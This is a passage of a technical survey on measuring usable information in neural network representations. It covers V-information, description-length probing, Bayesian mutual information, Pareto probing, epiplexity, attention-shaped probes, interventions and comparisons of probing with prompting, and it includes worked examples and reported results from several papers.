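*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses PVI to measure how hard it is to predict Reddit moderators' decisions from the text of a comment. The researchers used the frequency of each decision as f₀. Comments over which human moderators had disagreed had lower PVI than undisputed ones. Comments on which a bot and a human had made different decisions, such as when the human restored a comment the bot had removed, had higher PVI, which suggests that many of the bots' mistakes were obvious from the text.

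PVI was also the strongest predictor of whether Llama 70B would agree with a moderator. Increasing PVI by two standard deviations multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.65. Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are "inherently" harder, but this overstates the result, because some of them might be easy for a model that also saw the rest of the conversation.

V-information can also measure whether a change to the input helps a limited observer. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) proposes V-information as a measure of image quality for tasks such as detecting a signal in an image before and after a computer restores it.

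In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Giulio Frey and Ethayarajh ask whether online sellers' listings have changed in ways that influence AI shopping agents. They drew on more than six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and had GPT-5-mini read each listing in their samples and decide whether to select it. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict these decisions, training one pair of models on listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and another pair on listings from after it.

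The average PVI was 0.645 bits before the release and 0.788 bits after it. Because the researchers had balanced the two decisions, the maximum was 1 bit, so the rise of 0.143 bits was about 40% of the largest possible rise. Rephrasing old listings with GPT-5-mini raised their PVI by only 0.018 bits, and the PVI of drug labels, whose wording is tightly regulated, did not rise over the same period. The median listing had doubled in length, but the researchers still found a significant rise in PVI after controlling for length, price, reviews and other characteristics.

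Using separate models for each period is the right choice here because PVI depends on the distribution. But after balancing, there were about 154,000 earlier listings and only 45,000 later ones. Held-out estimates tend to be lower with less training data, so the true rise may be larger than estimated.

In a study with human readers, the later listings contained 0.015 fewer bits of usable information about the readers' own choices (the 95% interval for the difference was −0.044 to 0.014). The change therefore seems specific to machines, though the data cannot show that ChatGPT caused it or that sellers intended it. A higher PVI does not mean that agents select more listings, because PVI also rises when poor listings become easier to reject.

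## Information content or ease of extraction: rival measures

BERT's vectors provably hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence they encode. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that probing made sense, because they still thought probes should estimate mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues continued to use probes and concluded that mutual information was the wrong quantity to measure.

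Their simplest example is a representation that gives every distinct sentence its own integer. These integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do. A defender of mutual information can consistently reply that the integers contain the information for anyone who has the complete list of sentences, but few people who probe a network want to know what someone with that list could work out.

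Pimentel and colleagues asked for a formal definition of ease of extraction, and two of them proposed one the next year. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to measure ease.

### Reading a learning curve

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares measures by plotting a probe's expected loss on new data against the number of labelled examples it has trained on. Several of the rival measures are different quantities read from this curve.

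Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common and each sentence has one word to tag. One representation is a single bit that gives the tag. Another is a serial number unique to each sentence. The learner keeps separate counts for each value of the representation R. If a value has occurred n times, k of them with the tag "noun", the learner gives "noun" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

After 20 sentences, ten of each kind, the learner with the tag bit assigns a probability of 11/12 to the correct label of a new sentence, so its loss is 0.126 bits. The learner with serial numbers has never seen the new sentence's number, so its loss is still 1 bit. If there are finitely many sentences and each learner sees every sentence often enough, both losses approach zero.

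Mutual information and V-information depend only on this far end of the curve, because both assume the observer already has the best allowed predictor. If V is the set of all probability tables, both representations have 1 bit of V-information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs.

### Description length and model evidence

Minimum description length adds up the losses along the curve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, Alice sends a block of labels, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and that probe's probabilities determine the cost of the next block. With K labels and a first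 block of t₁ examples, the total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q(next block of labels | its representations)

where q is always the latest probe. If Alice sends one label at a time, the 20 labels above cost 2 log₂ 11 = 6.9 bits with the tag bit and 20 bits with serial numbers. A probe on ELMo's context-free layer was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly and gave similar results.

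Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, arrive at nearly the same quantity from Bayesian statistics. They ask how strongly a representation and a probe together favour the right answers before seeing any labels. Their measure is the model evidence, the probability that the labels receive on average over all the probes in a prior P:

evidence(R, P) = ∫ p(y₁, …, y_N | r₁, …, r_N, θ) p(θ|P) dθ

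θ stands for the probe's weights, and P includes its architecture and the strength of its weight decay. A representation's score is its highest log evidence over the available choices of P. A family that is too simple cannot fit the labels, while one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labellings.

In the noun-and-verb example, a uniform prior over the probability of "noun" for each value of the tag bit gives the labels an evidence of 1/11 × 1/11. The negative logarithm of this is 6.9 bits, the same as the length of the online code. The two agree because the probability of a list of labels is the product of the probability of each label given the earlier ones. The log evidence is therefore minus the area under a Bayesian learner's loss curve.

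Immer and colleagues tested 28 tasks. BERT had higher evidence than fastText for dependency labels in all six languages, but fastText did better on tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. They suggest that fastText's use of word fragments helps in Turkish, where words consist of many such pieces. On the word-level tasks, the best probe usually had at least one hidden layer, so a linear probe is not necessarily the best way to measure ease of extraction. Linear probes could also overfit when their weight decay was too weak.

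### An agent with limited data

Bayesian mutual information, which Pimentel and Cotterell proposed in 2021, is the height of the curve at a chosen point. An agent starts with a prior over possible distributions and updates it on a dataset d_N of N examples. The agent's information about Y is

I_θ(R→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

Each H_θ is a cross-entropy. The agent's beliefs supply the predictions, but the true distribution determines how often each case occurs. After 20 examples, the tag bit gives the agent 1 − 0.126 = 0.874 bits and the serial number gives 0 bits.

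Under this definition, unlike in Shannon's theory, data can add information because examples improve the agent's beliefs. Information can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell imagine two independent variables and an agent that wrongly expects them to match. If each variable has two equally likely values, the agent initially gives a match a probability of 2/3. Matches happen half the time, so the agent's cross-entropy when predicting one variable from the other is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the other variable. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

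Their proof that processing can help uses a count whose average the agent does not know. The probability that the label is 1 depends on how far the count is above or below that average, through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the average is 4 but the agent thinks 4 and 6 are equally likely. The agent then learns nothing about the label from a count of 5, because it considers the count as likely to be one above the average as one below. If someone subtracts the true average first, the agent sees +1 and correctly gives the label 1 a probability of 0.73. Subtraction is invertible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. It helps because whoever performed it knew the average, much as BERT's weights contain information from its training text.

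As the number of examples N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution, and V-information if it does not, under some technical conditions in both cases. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of Bayesian mutual information against N. In their experiments on English dependency labels, BERT and related models gave negative information with few examples, while fastText gave positive information. They attribute the negative values to overfitting of high-dimensional vectors under a weak prior.

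The probes in these experiments were only approximately Bayesian. A true Bayesian agent averages over all the weights that fit the data, but Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set. Averaging usually makes predictions more cautious, so some of the negative information may come from using a single set of weights.

### The cost of reaching a chosen loss

Both description length and Bayesian mutual information depend on N, so a ranking of representations can change when more labels arrive. Whitney and colleagues instead fix the loss ε that counts as solving the task, and measure what it costs to get there. If L(n) is the expected loss after n examples, their two measures are

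sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

They illustrate the problem with labels that depend on whether a secret subset of the d input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, correct perhaps 90% of the time, and the other is the raw input. With far fewer than d examples, the noisy copy gives better predictions. With somewhat more than d, a learner that solves linear equations can identify the subset and predict perfectly from the raw input. That result depends on the learner, since a logistic probe on the raw bits would get zero V-information if the subset had two or more bits, as in the exclusive-or example.

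The same reversal occurred with handwritten digits. Whitney and colleagues compared raw pixels, features from a network trained on other images, and features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The losses and lengths below are in nats, and ε is 0.1.

| | Other-image features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
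| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Loss after 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Labels needed to reach ε | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | More than 1,705 |

With 60 labels, description length ranks the autoencoder best of the three representations, although none yet supports good predictions. With 31,936 labels, it still ranks the autoencoder above raw pixels, because it includes the early losses as well as the final one. That may suit someone with few labels, but someone who needs a loss of 0.1 would choose the pixels.

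Pimentel and Cotterell object that surplus description length becomes infinite as the data grow. They are right if ε is the lowest achievable loss, although Whitney and colleagues describe that version as bounded too. In the noun-and-verb example, the tag bit eventually allows perfect prediction, but with ε = 0 the surplus after n balanced examples is 2 log₂(n/2 + 1) bits, which grows without limit. If ε is higher, a learner whose loss keeps falling towards the lowest achievable loss gets below ε after finitely many examples, and the surplus stops growing.

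*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that surplus description length requires practically unlimited data and a known optimal loss. The second criticism does not apply when the researcher chooses a loss threshold instead. The paper replaces the optimal loss with the trained model's test loss, so anyone can compute excess description length for a dataset of any size. But a low value is ambiguous. Excess description length is zero if a probe learns nothing, because its loss never falls, and also if the probe is perfect from the start.

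Mao and colleagues extend the idea of measuring effort to training the language model itself. A mathematical problem with one right answer already determines that answer, so training cannot add Shannon information about the answer, but can make the model better at computing it. They define a model's reachability as the highest expected performance that an allowed set of training procedures can achieve within a fixed budget. Two saved versions of the language model OLMo each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same training, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

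The definition uses expected performance, and best runs can exaggerate the difference between two versions. When Mao and colleagues trained two versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, the best final scores were 9.5% and 80%, but the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that a single number cannot show the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both counts. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and they use the area under it, called the hypervolume, to summarize the representation.

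For a linear probe with weight matrix W, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm,

‖W‖_* = Σ σᵢ(W)

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels of the training words and measure how many of the shuffled labels the same architecture can memorize.

When only very simple probes were allowed, one-hot codes for words beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues call this result nonsensical and use it to argue that simplicity alone is as bad a criterion as accuracy alone. A simple probe can do little more than recognize the word, and giving each word its usual tag is already 86% accurate in English. The complexity measure may also have favoured the one-hot codes, because their vectors were trainable, unlike BERT's, but the nuclear norm counts only the probe's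 weight matrix W.

Another weakness of the nuclear norm is that it depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 10 lets a probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so the vectors appear easier to use. Researchers can avoid this by first putting all representations on the same scale.

When complexity was measured with shuffled labels, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 for full dependency parsing in English, and fastText had 0.40. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText scored higher in Marathi, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25. The harder task therefore separates the representations better, though not in every language.

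### Four cases

The table compares each of four representations with a more usable counterpart that has the same mutual information: the exclusive-or pair with its unscrambled version, serial numbers with BERT's vectors, encrypted text with the plain text, and an untrained network with a trained one. The conclusions follow from the definitions, except where the table gives a measurement. They assume ordinary probes, realistic amounts of data and one fixed encryption key.

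| Measure | Exclusive-or scrambling | Unique integer | Encrypted text | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal, if both networks are injective |
| V-information | Zero for logistic probes, equal for MLPs | Near zero as one number, equal as a one-hot code | Near zero, unless V contains the key | Usually lower for linear probes |
| Description length | Longer | No saving | No saving | Longer: 294 kilobits against 192 |
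| Bayesian mutual information | Lower | Zero or below | Zero or below | Lower while data are limited |
| Sample complexity and surplus | Higher | Needs nearly every sentence labelled | Threshold out of reach | Higher |
| Pareto hypervolume | Lower: needs a more complex probe | Only the commonest label | Only the commonest label | Lower |
| Model evidence | Lower | No better than ignoring R | No better than ignoring R | Lower |

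All the measures of ease can penalize scrambling, but only because their probes learn some functions more easily than others. An invertible scrambling only renames the values of R, so the learner that keeps separate counts for every value performs just as well at every point on the curve. Hewitt and colleagues make the related point that description length still requires a choice of probe family.

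When a representation gives each sentence a unique integer, V-information differs from measures that count the examples a probe needs. A linear softmax probe on a one-hot encoding of that integer is a look-up table with one entry per sentence. The best such table predicts as well as possible given the sentence, so the V-information equals the mutual information. The usual held-out estimate would be near zero, because almost every test sentence would be new. In this case the estimate is closer than V-information itself to what researchers mean by ease of extraction.

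Encryption shows that a task that needs few examples can still need a lot of computation. Model evidence and Bayesian mutual information limit what an ideal Bayesian agent knows, but not how much it can compute. If the agent's prior includes all 256-bit keys, the right one has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, so encoding the labels takes at most 256 bits more with the encrypted text than with the plain text. This is negligible compared with the 192,000 bits in the table. In practice, the encrypted text doesn't shorten the code for the labels because the probe is an MLP that cannot search through the keys.

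For untrained networks, the best evidence comes from Voita and Titov, who replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random matrices. On part-of-speech tagging, the first layer's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, and its code length grew by half. They say that the untrained model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one, which is true of their compression ratios but not of the bits saved. The code length was 462 kilobits with the context-free embeddings, and the trained layer reduced it by 270 kilobits and the untrained one by 168, or 62% as much. In an exception to the general pattern, the trained second layer did slightly worse than the untrained one at deciding which phrases refer to the same thing (56.8 kilobits against 54.3 under the variational code).

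Immer and colleagues report that random representations never beat trained ones. But they drew new random numbers for every occurrence of a word, so their random vectors, unlike an untrained network's, contained no information about the text.

### Epiplexity

All these measures start from a label that someone has chosen. Finzi and colleagues instead ask how much there is to learn from the data as a whole. They define epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract.

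Let X be a dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can generate data and calculate probabilities within T, P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the first term for P*, and time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the second. A long string of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the distribution. The string 010101… has little of either. Natural text has both, since it has many regularities but remains partly unpredictable.

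Finzi and colleagues use the distinction to address three apparent paradoxes:

- Deterministic computation cannot create Shannon information, yet the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, with only the rules to start from.
- The order of the data makes no difference to their total Shannon information, yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.
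- No model can fit data better than the process that generated them, so learning seems to be no more than copying that process. Yet a model can contain more structure than its source.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, illustrates the third paradox. An observer with enough time could predict the grid by running the rules step by step, but one with too little time does better to learn which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they collide. The best program for this second observer can be longer than the rules, so computation has produced structure to learn. A secure pseudorandom generator, by contrast, produces apparent randomness but almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that its output has almost constant epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time.

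The proof that high epiplexity exists is much weaker than the examples suggest. Assuming that one-way functions exist, it guarantees data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, a very slow rate, for strings of n bits. The evidence for larger amounts comes from neural networks. One estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, much like excess description length. The other is the total KL divergence between a teacher network and a student network trained on data the teacher generates. The first estimate is usually larger, but the two are well correlated.

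Epiplexity captures one point on the trade-off between the length of a description and how well it fits the data. The Kolmogorov structure function describes the whole trade-off for a given string, giving the best fit that a k-bit description can achieve for each k. It is infeasible to compute, so Lee, Finn and Ermon propose a version with realistic limits on computation in *Relaxing the Kolmogorov Structure Function for Realistic Computational Constraints*. Their function is a sum over individual examples, and they use it to find easy or mislabelled ones, as other researchers do with pointwise V-information.

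Finzi and colleagues also define conditional epiplexity for labels, S_T(Y|R), as the length of the best program for predicting Y from R. It can fall as V-information rises. If R contains the label as one of its bits, a very short program can read it. If R instead contains two bits whose exclusive-or is the label, the program must be slightly longer, so this less usable representation has higher conditional epiplexity. But conditional epiplexity is also low when R is a coin toss unrelated to the label, because the best program ignores R. To tell the useful bit from the coin toss, a researcher also needs H_T(Y|R), the uncertainty that remains, which plays the same role as H_V(Y|R) in V-information.

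## Choosing the predictive family

V-information depends on the predictors in V as well as on the representation, so changing V can change which of two layers has more V-information. Measuring description length makes the choice of probe matter less, but researchers still have to choose a probe.

### A ranking that reverses

Let Y be a fair coin toss. The representation R₁ is a single bit that matches Y 90% of the time, as in the noun-and-verb example, so it has 0.531 bits of mutual information with Y. R₂ is a pair of fair bits, a and b, whose exclusive-or is Y, so it has 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

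A logistic probe gets all 0.531 bits from R₁ but nothing from R₂. A probe with one hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

One unit outputs 1 and the other outputs 0 when the bits differ, and both output 0 when they match. The score 10(h₁ + h₂) − 5 then gives the correct label a probability of 0.993, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like. With only one hidden unit, a probe can at best separate one pair of bits, such as (0, 0), from the other three, which gives 0.311 bits of usable information.

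| Predictors in V | V-information of R₁ | V-information of R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| One hidden unit | 0.531 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Two hidden units | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |

R₁ has more V-information than R₂ until the probe gets a second hidden unit, after which R₂ has more. Each ranking is correct for its own predictive family V. An engineer who plans to train a linear classifier on the representation should pick R₁, and one who plans to train a small neural network should pick R₂. A researcher who wants to understand the network itself has no such classifier to match and needs another reason for choosing V.

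### Reasons for choosing a family

Hewitt and colleagues treat the family V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning proposed that the distance between two words in a syntax tree matches the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Later researchers proposed other geometries. A high score supports the hypothesis being tested, while a low score counts against it but doesn't show that the information is absent. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't name a correct family, and say that the choice should rest on "theory-external reasons". They also note that simpler families have better error bounds, but this only favors simpler families in general.

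*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) starts from the fact that a network's vectors have no unique coordinates. A probe's success should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so the family should be stable when they change. Linear probes meet this condition for any invertible matrix A, because

W r = (W A⁻¹)(A r)

and a probe with weights WA⁻¹ is also linear. A family of probes that each read a single coordinate fails, because a rotation can spread the property over many coordinates. But the condition cannot cover every invertible recoding. A family that was stable under all of them would get the same score from the pair (a, b) as from (Y, b), which is the problem with mutual information again. The researcher still has to decide which recodings are harmless.

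### A probe shaped like an attention head

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) base the choice on the network's design. To estimate how much information a component could extract from its input, they give the probe the same form as that component. A language model's last step is usually a linear map followed by softmax, so the principle implies a linear probe there. In the middle of a transformer, the probe would instead match the component that takes the representation as input.

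Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector by two matrices, K and Q, and scores a pair of words i and j by

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ)·(Q rⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores for word i into weights that add up to 1. The attention-shaped probe uses the same formulas, with new matrices K and Q trained to predict syntax trees, in which each word except the root has a link to the word it depends on. A tree's probability is the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. The predictive family V is the set of all distributions that some K and Q can produce. For the prediction without input, the researchers replace the words' vectors with learned position vectors, so the results exclude what can be predicted from word position alone.

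They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees, using a more powerful neural parser. The probe's best results on three models were:

| Model | Best layer | V-information | Share of the 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, similar to Hewitt and Manning's, reached only 23 bits, so choosing the simpler probe, as is usual, would have underestimated what an attention head could extract. The probe extracted much less from an untrained BERT, and the pattern was similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

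The percentages depend on the parser, since a better one might find more than 31.2 bits. The probe is also slightly more capable than a real head, because its formula allows only sets of links that form a tree, a constraint a head lacks.

Copying one component instead of the whole network has a practical advantage. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if V were as large as BERT, its limits would matter little and imperfect training could account for most of the probe's excess loss. The result would then depend more on the training than on V.

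### From usable to used

None of BERT's own attention heads came close to reproducing syntax trees when their weights were put into the tree formula, although several heads might each handle part of the structure. It therefore remained an open question whether BERT uses the information that its heads could extract.

V-information is based on the best K and Q in the family, but a network can use only the K and Q it learned in training. Suppose a layer's state is (c, d), where c is the property, and the next layer multiplies c by zero. A linear probe can recover c perfectly, but c doesn't affect anything the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions this possibility and calls such information "leftover" from earlier processing.

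A probe with the same architecture as a model component gives an upper limit on what that component extracts, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. This limit applies to one attention head, and several heads or layers working together could extract more.

A probe may also reconstruct a property that the network never computed. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it does not choose in a simple symbolic world. In one experiment, a probe that could identify the chosen path could find the other by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds that had the same choice and candidates but differed in which unchosen path continued. When the candidates' representations were also kept identical, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations, because the result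 covers only one probe.

To show that a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see whether behaviour changes. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", where BERT has to choose between "goes" and "go". They trained a linear probe with weights θ to predict whether a word was singular or plural, then removed the direction it had found:

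r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

They repeated this until a linear probe could no longer detect grammatical number. BERT then became worse at predicting the verb, which is evidence that it had used the information. Removing number from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8, and removing it at the verb's position hurt performance only after layer 9.

The experiment also separated directions that BERT uses from ones it does not. Grammatical number was easy to read from both nouns and verbs, but removing the verb directions from the subject did not hurt BERT's choice, nor did removing the noun directions at the verb's position. When the researchers blocked the verb's direct attention to the subject, accuracy fell by at most about 10 points. When they blocked all words' attention to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other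 words, so a study that examines one attention head at a time could miss it.

Removing a property can also give misleading results. A drop in performance may come from damage to other information, so Lasri and colleagues also removed random directions as a control. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaces a vision-language model's hidden states with their average over the dataset, which makes this problem worse because it removes everything specific to the image, not just the property that the probe found. If performance does not drop after removal, the network may still be using a nonlinear trace of the property.

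Interventions also require choosing a family of functions. In a common test, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The copied part is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and researchers locate it with an invertible function called an alignment map, which is usually linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights passed such a test perfectly on a task they could not solve. This result is the causal counterpart of the injectivity argument about mutual information, and the remedy is again to restrict the family, here the family of maps.

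### Probing and prompting

Prompting is another way to read a language model's internal information, and it can lead to a different conclusion from probing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, compared the two on English audiobooks. Software had labelled each word as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent based on the recordings. The researchers predicted these labels from text with Qwen3.8 27B, an open language model. As a more powerful probe, they also tried a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence in both directions.

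| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0% |
| Qwen prompted without examples | 58.6% |
| Qwen prompted with 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on Qwen's word embeddings | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on Qwen's best layer | 66.7% |
| BiLSTM on random word vectors | 66.6% |
| BiLSTM on Qwen's word embeddings | 66.5% |
| BiLSTM on Qwen's best layer | 67.8% |

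Qwen's best layer beats the model's context-free embeddings by 3.8 points with a linear probe, so the layer makes information about context available. The lead shrinks to 1.3 points with a BiLSTM, a more powerful probe, because the BiLSTM can compute much of the effect of context from the embeddings. Someone who used only the BiLSTM might have concluded that Qwen's layers add little.

The prompted answers reflect context as well as word identity, though their accuracy does not show it. In a second test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took words that were prominent in some sentences but not in others, and measured how well each method separated the two cases for the same word. The AUC was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.63 for the prompt with 500 examples and 0.52 for the probe on the embeddings, so the prompted answers reflect context less than the linear probe's predictions do.

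Adjusting Qwen's answer probabilities to fit 500 labelled sentences raised its accuracy only to 62.3%. Asking Qwen which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help, and neither did asking it to compare words in pairs.

The probe trained on 116,263 utterances, while the longest prompt contained 500. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that more training makes the probe more precise and gives the language model no help. That defends the probe's result well as an estimate of V-information, which assumes the best predictor in V, but it is weaker support for the title's claim about what models "can tell you". The labels follow one program's measure of how words sound, and a probe can learn that convention from two million labelled words. The researchers think the model's answers follow a different but plausible notion of emphasis. The experiment shows that these prompts did not bring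 out all the information, and a better way of asking might bring out more.

A prompt can also fail because the model has trouble with the task itself. A linear probe on the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, which accepts speech, was right 74.4% of the time. The instruction-tuned version was right only 39.2% of the time when prompted with the recording, less than the 48.0% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. When allowed to answer freely, it mostly repeated the spoken words without labelling them.

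### Can a small probe learn the answers?

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions to test seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B from different stages of training. On many tasks, the probe did better than the model's written answers. The study used V-probing, which Ye and colleagues (2024) devised in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* for questions about a variable, such as whether a given quantity is needed to solve a problem. The V stands for "variable" and is unrelated to V-information.

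A V-probe appends the variable, enclosed in special tokens, to the problem and applies a linear classifier to the final state. Training adjusts the classifier, the special tokens' embeddings and a small update to the other input embeddings, while the rest of the model stays frozen. Changing the embeddings changes what the frozen network computes, so the predictors in V include the whole network, not just a linear classifier on a fixed R.

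In 10 of 16 tasks, the probe, applied before the model had written anything, was more accurate than the model's written answers. Training after pretraining improved written answers much more than it improved the probe's accuracy. On the hardest true-or-false puzzles about who lives in which house, the largest gains were 30 points for written answers and 2 for the probe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models acquire reasoning ability in pretraining, and that later training mainly improves how they develop their internal states while writing.

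This conclusion requires that the probe reads the answers from the model and does not learn to solve the puzzles itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that it has too few trainable parameters to do so. Suppose that N true-or-false labels are independent coin tosses about which the model holds no information, and that the probe's parameters can store at most P bits. The probe's predictions can then contain at most P bits of information about the labels, and the expected training accuracy is at most

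½ + √( (ln 2 / 2) · P/N )

For P/N = 0.01, the limit is about 56%. By this reasoning, if the probe does much better, the model must have contained information about the labels.

The theorem is sound, but its conditions do not fit the experiment. One problem is that the limit is useful only if P is small, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate P. Once P/N reaches 0.72, the formula allows 100% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so a V-probe for the true-or-false house puzzles has more than 28,000 trainable parameters, even excluding those tied to individual vocabulary entries. With 20,000 training examples, storing half a bit per parameter is enough to bring P/N to about 0.72.

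The theorem also concerns training accuracy, while the study reports accuracy on new puzzles, where memorizing random labels doesn't help. Test accuracy can mislead if the probe instead learns a rule that also works on new puzzles.

Assuming random labels rules out the possibility that a probe succeeds by learning a rule behind them. But a puzzle's answer follows from its text, so a short rule may predict any number of labels. If every true statement began with the same word, a probe could label millions of them correctly with a few bits of storage. A probe can therefore be highly accurate because the labels follow a rule it can learn, even if the model had not worked out the answers.

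A probe with few parameters can still be trained on a lot of data. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024) calculates that the original V-probing settings used 25% to 50% as many training tokens as the language model's pretraining.

A better check is to train the same probe on a model with random weights. Zhang and colleagues did this and report that the probe was about as accurate as always guessing the most common label. That is true of most of their tasks, but not of multiple-choice MuseD, where the model must combine statements such as "All Q are not N" and choose one of four relations between two terms. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on this task, while the probe on the random model reached 35% at the hardest level and 55% and 57% at the two easier ones.

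The wording of the puzzles probably explains this. At the two easier levels, every premise is necessary. By the rules of syllogisms, a negative premise makes the conclusion negative, and a premise about "some" limits the conclusion to "some". Spotting "not" and "there exists" should therefore give the answer in most cases without reasoning through the premises, so the pretrained model's perfect scores at those levels are weak evidence that it reasoned.

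At the hardest level, which adds irrelevant premises, the probe still scored 89% on the pretrained model, compared with 35% on the random one. Pretraining made the answers easier to extract, but the random-model control cannot show whether the pretrained model computed the answers or only produced features from which the probe could learn to compute them.

Comparing the probe's predictions with the model's own answers gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses the information. On the hardest true-or-false house puzzles, the probability that the initial probe assigned to the correct answer hardly predicted whether the instruction-tuned Qwen model's written answer would be correct (AUC 0.55). After the model wrote out its reasoning, the AUC was 0.86, but by then the probe could also draw on the conclusions in the text.

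Ye and colleagues found a closer match in a small model trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. On one set of unfamiliar problems, their probe correctly classified at least 93% of quantities as necessary or unnecessary. For the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate, the probe was right only 32% to 49% of the time. The probe and the model tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that both relied on the same information, but only an intervention could confirm this.
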